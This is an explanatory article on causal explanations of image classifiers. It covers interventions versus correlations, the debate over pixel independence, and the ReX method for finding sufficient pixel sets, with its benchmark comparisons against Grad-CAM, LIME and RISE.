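# Causal Explanations of Image Classifiers: From Pixels to Concepts

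## What a causal explanation of an image classifier has to say

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "bicycle" or "tumour". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose coefficients an algorithm has fitted to labelled pictures. The millions of coefficients mean nothing to a reader, so people ask for explanations. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) put the question as "Why did the neural network classify the input the way it did?" A causal explanation answers this question by stating what in the picture, if altered, would change the label.

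A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size, has 150,528 of them, because each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. The classifier turns the list into one score per class. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, a method for explaining classifiers, write this as f: X → ℝ^C, where C is the number of classes and f_c(x) is the score of class c for image x. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. The function is fixed after training, so the same pixels always give the same scores. Anybody who can run the classifier can alter some pixels, run it again and compare the scores.

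Many popular explanation methods give each pixel or region a weight, but the weight does not necessarily describe how the prediction would change if that pixel or region were altered. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that split a prediction into one contribution per input, distinguishes these weights from causal effects. A causal effect is what happens to the prediction after an outside intervention, whereas most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution.

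### Daylight, shadows and shops

A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables. An arrow from X to Y means that changing X from outside makes a difference to Y for at least one setting of all the other variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) adds that whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the diagram includes: an arrow from a gas knob to a flame becomes two arrows once the gas level is added.

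Suppose a street is described by three yes-or-no variables: daylight, shadows on the pavement and open shops. Daylight causes shadows and causes shops to open, so an arrow runs from daylight to each, and no arrow connects shadows and shops. Daylight has probability 0.5. Shadows appear with probability 0.9 in daylight and 0.1 without it (a street lamp may cast a few). The shops are open with probability 0.8 in daylight and 0.2 without it.

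A structural causal model is a causal graph together with an equation for each variable. In *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) write the equations as X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i), where PA_i stands for the direct causes of X_i and U_i for outside influences. For the shops, U could be a random number between 0 and 1, and the shops would be open if U is below 0.8 in daylight or below 0.2 in the dark. The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side determines the left but not the reverse, so opening the shops at night does not cause daylight.

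Now somebody looks out of the window and sees shadows. Shadows are evidence of daylight, whose probability rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

and the chance of open shops rises with it:

P(open | shadows) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

If the observer sees no shadows, the same calculation gives 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. Suppose a film crew paints shadows on the pavement whatever the hour. In the model, "shadows := 1" replaces the old equation for shadows, and the arrow from daylight to shadows disappears from the graph. A painted shadow carries no news about the sun, so the probability of daylight stays at 0.5:

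P(open | do(shadows = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Painting every shadow out also gives 0.5. Daylight causes the whole gap between 0.74 and 0.26. It is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two variables correlated although neither affects the other.

Nobody could have learned this from the correlation between shadows and shops alone. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example of two genes that have the same strong correlation with a bodily trait. Knocking out one gene reduces the trait because that gene is a cause of it, but knocking out the other does nothing because a confounder produced the correlation. Both genes still predict the trait well in people whose genes nobody has altered, just as shadows remain a good sign that the shops are open.

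Another kind of claim, the counterfactual, concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) rank association, intervention and counterfactuals as successive levels, and argue that evidence at one level does not justify claims at the next. They study the inner workings of language models, and find that correlations there are regularly reported as effects. For the pixels of an image classifier, interventions and counterfactuals are unusually close. The classifier has no hidden randomness, so running it on an altered picture shows what it would have returned for that picture. It is harder to determine how the picture itself would have looked if the scene had been different.

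### From the scene to the score

A photograph reaches its label in two steps. Objects, weather, lighting and camera settings produce the pixels, and the pixels produce the scores. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, draw thin arrows from concepts, meaning properties that people can name such as "car" or "night-time", to the image, and a thick arrow from the image to the classifier's output. In symbols,

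I = g(C_0, …, C_k, ε_I), and the output is f(I),

where the C's are concepts, g is the process that makes images and ε_I is everything else that affects the picture. Nobody can write down g for ordinary street photographs. The thick arrow is f, and whoever holds the model can compute it. Anything in the scene that affects the output must do so through the pixels, so two scenes that happen to give identical pixels get identical scores.

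The direction of causation depends on which of these steps an explanation is about. In a brain scan, the tumour causes the pale patch, but inside the computer, the pixels of the patch cause the output "tumour". *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) therefore distinguishes the true feature of an object from the number given to the program. The two normally agree, but an intervention on the input can make them differ. We can then work out the effect of the intervention on the output without knowing how the true features affect one another.

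Their smallest example has two inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always equal to each other in the data, and a function that returns the first: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The average output is 0.5. *Seeing* that the second input is 1 raises the expected output to 1, because the first input must then also be 1. *Setting* the second input to 1, while the first keeps its usual distribution, leaves the expected output at 0.5. A method that conditions on observed values therefore gives credit to an input that the function never uses, which corresponds to the shadows in the street example.

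Chockler and Halpern describe the step from pixels to output as a two-layer causal model, in which outside influences determine the pixels and the pixels determine the output. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses the same model. Both accounts treat the pixels as causally independent of one another, though Chockler and Halpern doubt this assumption.

### Two graphs that can disagree

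The data-generating graph shows the causal relations in the world that produced the images, with variables such as daylight, shadows and shops. The classifier's graph shows what changes a given classifier's output. The two graphs may share most of their variables but have different arrows.

Suppose a classifier is trained to tell from street photographs whether shops are open, and it responds only to shadows. It gives "open" a score of 0.74 when a photograph has shadows and 0.26 when it has none, so editing shadows into a photograph that lacked them raises the score. "Shadows change the output" is therefore a correct explanation of this classifier, even though painting the same shadows on the real pavement would not open the shops.

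In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately chose 20 training pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They trained a simple classifier on features from a pre-trained neural network. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. It misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf. An explanation that attributes this prediction to the snow is correct, even though snow does not turn a dog into a wolf and the correlation existed only because the experimenters chose the pictures that way.

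The experimenters then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or background as a possible feature. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The shift is large, though the sample is small and the same people answered twice.

LIME hides regions of the image and records how the classifier's output changes, but something has to fill each hidden region. *LIMEtree* (2020), a later paper on the same family of methods, points out that filling a patch of snow with its own average colour gives an off-white patch that still looks like snow. Filling with black gave a different explanation of the husky picture. The effect of removing the snow therefore has no definite value until we specify what replaces it. This weakens the evidence from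 that one image more than it weakens the general finding, which also rests on how the classifier sorted the 60 test pictures.

The graphs can also differ in the opposite way, when a correlation is strong in the world but the classifier does not respond to it. Goyal and colleagues imagine a classifier that has learned to recognise bicycles without relying on cars, even though the two usually appear together in its training pictures. Editing out the cars barely changes the score for "bicycle", so "car" does not belong in the explanation.

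The two graphs are easiest to confuse when the same word names a variable in both. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), "young" is both a property of the person in a portrait and the label a classifier gives the portrait. Making the person old in the causal model makes grey hair and glasses more likely. Whether the classifier then changes its label is a separate question, and because classifiers make mistakes, the two values can differ even before any intervention. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* includes a brain scan with a tumour that a classifier labels "no tumour". The explanation is a very small change to the pixels that would have made the classifier answer "tumour". This change helps explain the classifier's mistake but doesn't alter the patient's diagnosis.

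Neither graph is right for every purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of ranking inputs, one based on setting them and one based on observing them. In the first test, which considered what a rejected loan applicant could change to alter the bank model's output, resetting the inputs ranked highest by the intervention-based method lowered the predicted risk of default far more than resetting those ranked highest by the observational method. The second test used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 because it spread credit across correlated genes even when the fitted model used only one of them. This makes for a better list of genes to test in the laboratory, but it doesn't show which of them are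 causes, which were known in this case only because the experimenters had simulated the response.

### One image or a whole class

A local explanation concerns one image: why did this photograph get the label "macaw"? A global explanation concerns a whole class: what makes this classifier answer "macaw" in general? Russo and colleagues start with the local kind. Their method removes one concept from an image, has another program paint in a plausible background, and records the fall in the score of the original label,

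s = f_ŷ(x) − f_ŷ(x̃),

where ŷ is that label and x̃ the edited image. Collecting these falls over many images gives the global kind. For macaws, removing what the method had identified as "plumage" or "tropical bird" caused very large average drops, and removing the beak or the eye caused very small ones.

A global effect is an average, so it can hide local effects. If removing the branch under the bird raises the score in half the pictures and lowers it by as much in the other half, the global effect is zero even though every local effect is nonzero. Goyal and colleagues argue that global explanations are also more exposed to confounding, because they summarise a collection of images in which concepts occur together. With a single image, there is nothing to confound, because there is only a list of pixels and a function that turns it into scores. They make an exception for methods that fill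 hidden regions using a model trained on data, which can reintroduce the correlations in that data.

Checking any of this requires ground truth, meaning an independently known answer, and the two graphs require different ones. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features that produce the true label from the features that influence the model, including spurious ones. The wolf classifier relies on snow, so an explanation that highlights the snow is correct, but it would be marked wrong if it were scored against the outline of the animal.

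For a local explanation of the classifier, the ground truth for a part S of the image x is the change in output when S is removed, f(x) − f(x without S). Removing a part from a photograph requires guessing what was behind it, and a poor guess may itself change the output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore favour artificial images, such as those in FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds assembled from beaks, wings and other parts. An experimenter can remove the wings from one of these birds without leaving a hole in the image. Even then, the measure covers only the interventions the experimenter performs. If the beak and the tail are each enough for the label, removing either one alone may change nothing, and both will then look unimportant.

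The ground truth for a global explanation would be the average of such differences over all the images in question, each paired with a version that differs in one property. Measuring it requires control over how the images are generated and a decision about which images to include. Goyal and colleagues reflect this in their notation by marking the average with g, the process that generates the images. The same classifier can have a different true global effect for photographs from a ski resort than for photographs from a beach.

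## Why there is no agreed causal graph over pixels

The ground truths described so far are numbers, such as the change in a classifier's output when a computer-generated bird loses its wings. A ground-truth causal graph must instead be right about every pair of variables. People could settle a disagreement about shadows and shops with an experiment using paint, but it is unclear what experiment would settle one about the pixels of a photograph. Most explanation methods assume that pixels have no causal effect on one another, and researchers dispute whether this is a fact about images or a convenient shortcut.

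### What a graph needs before it can be right or wrong

A causal graph needs well-defined variables, because otherwise "change X" can mean several things with different results. *But Where Do the Variables of My Causal Model Come From?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of total cholesterol, which combines LDL and HDL. In the example, LDL harms the heart and HDL protects it. One diet may raise the total through LDL and another through HDL, so studies of "raising cholesterol" can reach opposite conclusions about heart disease. The conflict disappears when LDL and HDL are separate variables. Casini, Moneta and Capasso show in *Variable Definition and Independent Components* that ill-defined variables can also cause errors in the standard algorithms for causal discovery, which infer a causal graph from data.

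The graph also needs variables that somebody can change separately, and mechanisms that stay the same when other things change. Each equation of a structural causal model describes one mechanism. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) illustrates this stability with weather stations, where altitude affects temperature. Stations in Austria and Switzerland stand at different altitudes, so the countries' overall figures may differ, but the expected temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both. A rule for predicting altitude from temperature does not carry over in this way.

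Finally, there has to be something to check the graph against. *The Causal Chambers* (2024) describes two laboratory devices, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, whose causal graphs are known, and reports additional experiments for every arrow in those graphs. Researchers can then score a causal discovery algorithm by how much of each graph it recovers.

### A bar in a row of five pixels

A pixel is well defined as a number at a known position in a list, but that position is not a thing in the scene. Suppose a row of five pixels shows a dark bar on a light background. The bar covers pixels 2 and 3, and we want to know what would happen to pixel 2 if pixel 3 were light. Sliding the bar one place to the left makes pixel 3 light and leaves pixel 2 dark, while sliding it two places to the right makes both pixels light. "Make pixel 3 light" is therefore as ambiguous as "raise cholesterol", because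 the effect depends on how the change is made.

The relation between the two pixels is also unstable. The bar can take one of four places, and how often it takes each one depends on the photographer:

| Dark pixels | Every place equally likely | Bar usually near the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

If the places are equally likely, pixel 3 is dark in two of the four cases, so its chance of being dark is 0.5. Knowing that pixel 2 is dark leaves two possible places, and pixel 3 is dark in one of them, so the chance is still 0.5. The two pixels are statistically independent. If the photographers usually centre the bar, the chance that pixel 3 is dark is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. Given that pixel 2 is dark, it rises to

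0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875,

and given that pixel 2 is light, it falls to 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5.

An algorithm that looks for independence would find no link between pixels 2 and 3 in the first collection but would have to add one in the second. The two collections differ only in framing, with the same bar, camera and light. Changing where people put the weather stations left the rule from altitude to temperature intact, but the similar change in framing creates a rule between pixels that was not there before.

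Now suppose that somebody opens the stored pictures and repaints pixel 2 dark in all of them. Pixel 3 keeps whatever value it had. Its chance of being dark stays at 0.5 in the first collection and 0.8 in the second:

P(pixel 3 dark | do(pixel 2 = dark)) = P(pixel 3 dark).

The correlation in the second collection therefore comes from the scene, where the bar's position is a confounder that determines both pixels. Schölkopf and colleagues relate this to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that any two statistically dependent quantities have a common cause, which may be one of the two. A graph whose only nodes are pixels cannot include the common cause here, which is the bar's position.

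Pixels are even harder to manipulate separately in real scenes. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, a finger moves and a cube falls. The change is small and local when described in terms of fingers and cubes, but many pixels change value at once. Moving the camera or changing the lighting can alter every pixel.

The graph would also be too large for any group of people to inspect and agree on. An image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 50,176 positions, which form about 1.26 billion pairs, and each pair could have an arrow in either direction or none. A deeper problem is that experiments would not help. A program could repaint the positions one at a time and record which others changed, but we know beforehand that none would. Experiments on the scene give answers that depend on how the experimenter changes the pixel, and more experiments would not remove that ambiguity.

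### Pixels and the features they make up

Adding nodes for visible features, such as "bar" or "ear", would not repair the graph, because the arrows from the pixels to these features would not be causal. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) argue in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* that pixels constitute the features of an image, as atoms constitute a table, rather than cause them. A causal relation requires that somebody could manipulate the two sides independently, at least to some extent. Nobody can remove the bar from the row of five pixels without changing a pixel, because the bar is just dark pixels side by side.

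The philosopher David Lewis set a similar requirement earlier, defining causal dependence only between distinct events (*Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Without this condition, almost any whole would depend causally on its parts. For example, if pixel 2 had been light, the row would not have contained a bar on pixels 2 and 3, but this follows from the definition of a bar and is not a causal effect.

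A real cat's ear causes certain pixels in a picture, as a tumour does in a brain scan, but the ear in the picture consists of those pixels. The arrows from pixels to output do pass the test, since a programmer could overwrite the score without changing the picture. Features can still have a place in a causal graph, but somebody first has to define them as functions of the pixels and say what it means to manipulate them. Chalupka and colleagues set out to do this.

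### Cameras and files

Imaging equipment can create causal arrows, or something close to them, between neighbouring pixels. Each spot on an image sensor collects electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it. In a type of sensor called a CCD, a very bright lamp can fill a spot beyond its capacity. The surplus charge then spills into neighbouring spots, usually along a column, and leaves a streak, an effect called blooming. Shading the overfilled spot would remove the streak from its neighbours, so one spot does affect another.

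Software creates further connections between pixels. Most colour cameras have a filter over each spot on the sensor that lets through only red, green or blue light, and a program estimates the two missing colours from the surrounding spots, a step called demosaicing. In its simplest form, the green value at a red spot is the average of the four adjacent green readings, so raising one green reading by 40 raises the estimated green value at each of the four adjacent red or blue spots by 10. JPEG compression connects pixels over a larger area. It divides the picture into blocks, usually 8 pixels by 8, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns and rounds the amount of each pattern. Repainting one pixel and saving the file again may therefore slightly alter other pixels in the block.

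In demosaicing and compression, the causal arrows run from an earlier version of the picture to a later one. A single green reading is a common cause of several finished pixel values, and none of those values affects the others. Blooming comes closest to a causal arrow between pixels, but it occurs between charges on the sensor, and only where the picture is overexposed. All these processes are over before a classifier receives the pixel values, so changing one value at that point does not change the others.

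### Known graphs that contain images

Researchers who work with images and known causal graphs do not draw arrows between pixels. One configuration of the light tunnel in *The Causal Chambers* includes a camera, and its graph has nodes for the camera's settings and a single node for the whole image. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) uses the same kind of tunnel and reports that pixel brightness rises roughly linearly with the lamp's setting until the centre of the image is overexposed. The lamp also switches on and off 2,000 times a second, so even this very simple system has variation that the known settings do not account for.

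*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) goes down to the level of single pixels. Its authors generated pictures of balls on a seesaw, reduced each to 16 by 16 black or white pixels, and modelled these 256 pixels as effects of four hidden yes-or-no events. Two of the events are the presence of a ball in either slot of a tray. They affect a third event, which affects a fourth. For each pixel j, the model has the form

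P(X_j = 1 | Z) = σ(β_j0 + β_j1 Z_1 + … + β_j4 Z_4),

where the Z's are the events, the β's are coefficients and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Once the four events are fixed, no pixel has any bearing on another. The method recovered the arrows among the events exactly, and this was possible to check because the authors had written the generator.

*Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026) takes images as input, but the nodes of its graph have known meanings, and it compares the altered images it produces with a simulator's output. It also assumes that the graph omits no common causes, an assumption that a graph of pixels alone would violate in almost every photograph. The task is harder when the nodes are not given. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) state that observations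 alone are not enough to learn both the high-level variables and their causal model from pixels. They prove that, under mild assumptions, pairs of images from before and after an unknown random intervention are enough.

### Whether pixels are causally independent

Explanation methods that work by hiding pixels usually assume that pixels are causally independent, meaning that the causal graph has no arrows between them. Chockler and Halpern define a set of variables as causally independent if setting some of them never changes the value of any other. Causally independent pixels can still be strongly correlated, as in the row of five pixels, and can still work together to produce the label. For example, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show a few pixels of a ladybird that a classifier labels "ladybug". Uncovering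 slightly more of the same photograph changes the label to "adolescent newt".

The assumption saves a lot of work. Chockler and Halpern prove that if it holds, along with some milder conditions, a smallest set of pixels that guarantees the label always includes part of an actual cause of the label. A program then only has to test whether the pixels are enough to guarantee the label. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021), a forerunner of the explanation tool ReX, similarly assumes that areas of an image are independent because this "significantly simplifies the definitions".

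Chockler and Halpern are not content with this. They write that "there may well be some causal connection between pixels in an image", and that good explanations will have to take it into account. Their example adapts a well-known story in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have done so. In the pixel version, two pixels each have a power switch, but the first pixel, when lit, turns the second off even if the second has power. A classifier labels the image "active" if either pixel is on. Writing ST and BT for the two switches, SH and BH for the two pixels and BS for the label, the equations are

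SH = ST,  BH = BT and not SH,  BS = SH or BH.

(The 2024 preprint has two slips here. It prints the second equation as "BH = BT and not BH", which has no solution when BT is 1, and it later names BT instead of BH as the variable to hold at 0.)

Suppose both switches are on. The possible changes are as follows:

| What happens | First pixel | Second pixel | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both switches stay on | on | off | active |
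| Somebody cuts the first pixel's power | off | on | active |
| The same, with the second pixel held off | off | off | inactive |
| Somebody blackens the first pixel in a stored copy | off | off | inactive |

Cutting the power to the first pixel does not change the label, so switching on that pixel fails the simplest test of a cause, which is whether the effect would have been absent without it. The definition that Chockler and Halpern use also allows holding other variables at their actual values during the test. The second pixel was actually off, and if it is held off, cutting the power to the first pixel makes the label "inactive". Switching on the first pixel therefore counts as a cause under this definition.

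The last two rows agree because blackening one pixel in a stored copy leaves every other pixel at its actual value. An explanation tool that ignores the coupling would therefore name the first pixel, as Chockler and Halpern do. But it would be wrong about the second row, which describes what the device would have shown without power to the first pixel.

Coupling can also change which pixels count as causes, as another of their examples shows if we read its variables as pixels. Pixel A always copies pixel B, both are on, and the label is positive if either is on. Turning B off also turns A off and changes the label, so B is a cause by itself. Turning A off leaves B on and the label unchanged, so A is neither a cause nor part of one, even though having A on is enough for a positive label. If the pixels were independent, the label would change only if both were turned off, so A and B together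 would be the cause.

Hana Chockler has also defended the opposite view with other co-authors. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, argue that covering a cat's ear does not change the pixels of its eye, though they admit that independence "might seem far-fetched", since pixels showing an ear usually have pixels showing an eye nearby. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, go further and call the assumption accurate and "not just a convenient approximation". They argue that a classifier works on data, not on what the data represent. In their view, the real world produced the correlations in the data, and hiding pixels disrupts those correlations without setting off further changes. Their examples are photographs overlaid with random patches of colour, which are still valid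 images and are unchanged outside the patches.

This is clearly correct for patches added to a stored image. The same authors extend the argument to a real object in front of the subject, where it is weaker because the object may cast a shadow or reflect light, and a camera with automatic exposure may darken or brighten the whole picture in response.

The exceptions they allow are also hard to reconcile with their reasoning. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening say that independence fails for tables of data, but changing a person's age in a spreadsheet does not change the entry for years of work experience. If a classifier works on data and not on what the data represent, the table's columns are as independent as the pixels. A half-covered cat is still a possible photograph, while a fifteen-year-old with thirty years of work experience is not a possible person, but this difference concerns how realistic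 the edited input is, not whether one entry affects another. Chockler and colleagues (2026) make a further exception for concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then compute the label from them. There, too, covering the ear does not change the eye's pixels, so any dependence would be among the concepts.

Whether pixels are causally independent depends on what "setting a pixel" means. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate the problem with an invented dialogue. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar sets B to 5, and A changes. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well, and she accepts only an attempt in which A stays as it was. No experiment could prove her wrong under this rule, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the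 rule would protect any model that fits the data collected without interventions. Pixel independence is equally untestable if "setting a pixel" means changing that pixel and no other. To test it, someone has to specify the action in advance. Independence holds if the action is overwriting one pixel's value in the classifier's input, but it usually fails if the action is moving an object in front of the lens.

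The two sides are therefore mostly discussing different graphs. Chockler and colleagues (2026) are right about the classifier's graph, which has an arrow to the output from each pixel that affects it and no arrows between pixels. Its pixels correspond to the inputs that Janzing and colleagues distinguish from an object's true features. The coupled pixels belong to the data-generating graph, because the device that produces the picture couples them. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* treats this kind of disagreement as appropriate, because what counts as a cause depends on the model, and people should debate which model better represents what they want to reason about.

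Disagreement remains over which questions an explanation should answer. Masking a cat's ear doesn't show what the classifier would have output if the cat had turned its head, because the ear and the eye would have moved together. Chockler and Halpern are right that explaining this case requires more than independent pixels. But the missing causal arrows run from the position of the head to both groups of pixels. An arrow from the ear's pixels to the eye's would wrongly imply that a sticker over the ear changes the eye's pixels.

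## ReX: explaining a label by the pixels that suffice for it

The open-source tool ReX searches for a small set of pixels that is enough by itself for the classifier to give an image the same label. It hides some of the pixels, runs the classifier again and attributes any change in the label to the hidden ones, assuming that the pixels of a stored image do not affect one another. Chockler and colleagues published the full account in June 2026. ReX needs only the classifier's top label, so it works even on a commercial system whose owner discloses nothing else.

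### Heat maps

Most tools for explaining image classifiers produce a heat map, which scores every pixel for importance and shows the highest scores in the hottest colours. Grad-CAM, one of the best known, needs access to the network's internals. It measures how strongly one class's score responds to the features in the last convolutional layer, which form a coarse grid over the image, and overlays the result on the image. This takes a single backward pass.

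LIME and RISE treat the classifier as a black box. LIME divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour or texture, and records the classifier's score as it hides different patches. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that predicts the score from the patches left visible. The weights become the heat map, so a poor initial division produces a poor map. RISE hides random parts of the image many times, without first dividing it into superpixels, and calculates a pixel's importance as the average score over the trials in which that pixel was visible.

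A high score therefore means something different in each map, and none of the maps shows how many of the highest-scoring pixels are needed to produce the label. ReX also computes a heat map, but only to find a set of pixels that it then tests on the classifier.

### Sufficient pixels and responsibility

The causal model behind ReX has one yes-or-no variable V_i for each pixel and a single output O. If V_i = 1, pixel i keeps its original value, and if V_i = 0, a fixed masking value replaces it. With a masking value of 0, the output is

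O = 1 if label(V ⊙ x) = label(x), and O = 0 otherwise,

where x is the image and ⊙ multiplies each pixel by its mask variable. As in the two-layer model of pixels and output, no arrows connect the inputs. The model describes one classifier's behaviour on one image.

A set of pixels is a sufficient explanation if the classifier gives the original label when all other pixels are masked, and no smaller set within it does the same. Another sufficient explanation elsewhere in the image may have fewer pixels.

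The responsibility of a pixel is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient explanation that contains it, or 0 if none contains it. Suppose we divide a photograph of a bus into four quadrants and treat each as a single pixel. The classifier outputs "bus" exactly when quadrants 1 and 3 are both visible. Of the 16 possible masks, four keep the label. They show quadrants 1 and 3 alone, with quadrant 2, with quadrant 4, or with both. Quadrants 1 and 3 form the only sufficient explanation, because the other three masks include unnecessary quadrants. Quadrants 1 and 3 therefore each have responsibility 1/2, and quadrants 2 and 4 have responsibility 0.

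*Explanations for Occluded Images*, the 2021 forerunner, used a different formula, 1/(k + 1). Here k is the smallest number of other pixels that somebody must hide before hiding this pixel changes the label. The two definitions can rank the same situations in opposite order:

| The label survives if | Responsibility of quadrant 1 (2021) | Responsibility of quadrant 1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| quadrants 1 and 3 are both visible | 1 | 1/2 |
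| quadrant 1 or quadrant 3 is visible | 1/2 | 1 |

The older number is high when the label cannot do without the pixel, and the newer one is high when the pixel needs little help to produce the label. (The printed pseudocode of the 2026 paper still contains 1/(k + 1). Taken literally, it would give all four quadrants of the bus the same responsibility, but the paper's own example gives 1/2 to each of two parts that are needed together, as the new definition does.)

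Chockler and colleagues prove that a sufficient explanation matches Halpern's definition of an actual cause, provided that the classifier gives a fully masked picture a different label. The match holds for the masked picture, where the label is absent because these pixels are hidden. Hiding the same pixels in the original photograph may not remove the label. In the second row of the table, for example, quadrant 1 is a sufficient explanation, but hiding it leaves the label "bus" in place because quadrant 3 is still visible.

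### How ReX searches

A 224 by 224 pixel image has 2^50,176 possible masks. Checking that a given set of pixels is sufficient takes only one run of the classifier, but confirming that no smaller set inside it is also sufficient is harder. Removing each pixel in turn and checking whether the label survives is not enough, because uncovering more of an image can change its label, as when the ladybird was relabelled a newt. A much smaller set may therefore be sufficient even when every set with one pixel fewer fails.

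Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set is a sufficient explanation is co-NP-complete. Their proof turns a logical formula into a small causal model in which all the inputs together form a sufficient explanation exactly when no assignment of values to the formula's variables makes it true. A method that solved every such problem quickly would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. ReX therefore computes an approximation.

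ReX begins by cutting the image at random into four rectangles. At least one rectangle is visible in 15 of the possible combinations, and the label of the whole image is already known, so ReX needs only 14 runs of the classifier. It computes each rectangle's responsibility from the results. By default, it then takes the smallest combination that kept the label and cuts each rectangle in it into four again. If that combination has two rectangles, ReX keeps one fully visible while it cuts up the other, and then swaps them.

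The cutting stops when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four parts have the same responsibility. Equal responsibility can result from where the cuts happened to fall. For example, the classifier may need all four quadrants to recognise an object in the exact centre, and their equal responsibility then doesn't show where the object is. ReX therefore starts again from another random division.

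ReX then divides each rectangle's responsibility equally among its pixels. With a responsibility of 1/2, a rectangle of 1,000 pixels adds 0.0005 to each pixel, while a rectangle of 10 pixels adds 0.05. ReX repeats the process from 20 random divisions and averages the results, which smooths away the edges of the rectangles. Finally, it starts from a blank picture and uncovers pixels in order of responsibility until the classifier returns the original label.

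Chockler and colleagues illustrate the process with an image of a bus partly hidden by a person. The map is blocky after one division, but after 100 it has a main peak at the rear tyre and a lower one on the other side of the person. The rear tyre alone is enough for "bus", but the front tyre is enough only with a small piece of the rear one.

The final set is certain to be sufficient, because ReX tests it on the classifier, but it may contain unnecessary pixels. *Explanations for Occluded Images* reports that its version of the algorithm found the best possible answer for more than 96% of images measuring 4 by 4 pixels, which are small enough to search exhaustively. That is weak evidence about images with 50,176 pixels. The method also assumes that the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible rectangles. Chockler and colleagues accept that this assumption can fail, especially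 for images altered to fool a classifier, but they did not see it fail in practice.

### Size, occlusions and the measures ReX loses

The other tools only rank pixels, so Chockler and colleagues applied ReX's last step to every tool's ranking, uncovering pixels until the label returned. They tested ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, which are convolutional networks, and a vision transformer (ViT), which divides the image into square patches and relates them to one another. On photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, the explanations covered the following average shares of the image:

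| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |

ReX produces the smallest explanations for all three classifiers. Its ranking is designed to minimise size, so this result mainly confirms that the search works. ReX took about 6 seconds per image in total, compared with about 4 for Grad-CAM.

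A test with inserted occlusions gives more independent evidence. The experimenters placed black patches on ImageNet photographs without changing the labels, so they knew which pixels an explanation should avoid. With ResNet50, 97% of the average ReX explanation lay outside the patches, compared with 89% for LIME and 85% for Grad-CAM. However, a high percentage is easier to achieve than it looks, since Kernel SHAP, another method that estimates each region's contribution, needed 66% of the image and still had 92% of its explanation outside the patches.

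Comparisons of the explanations with outlines drawn by people gave mixed results. On the VOC2012 photographs, with ResNet50, 64% of ReX's explanation fell inside the outlined objects, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM. On ECSSD, a collection of more complex images, Grad-CAM had 67%, LIME 65% and ReX 62%. A low overlap does not prove that an explanation is wrong, because the classifier may be relying on the background, as with the wolves in snow.

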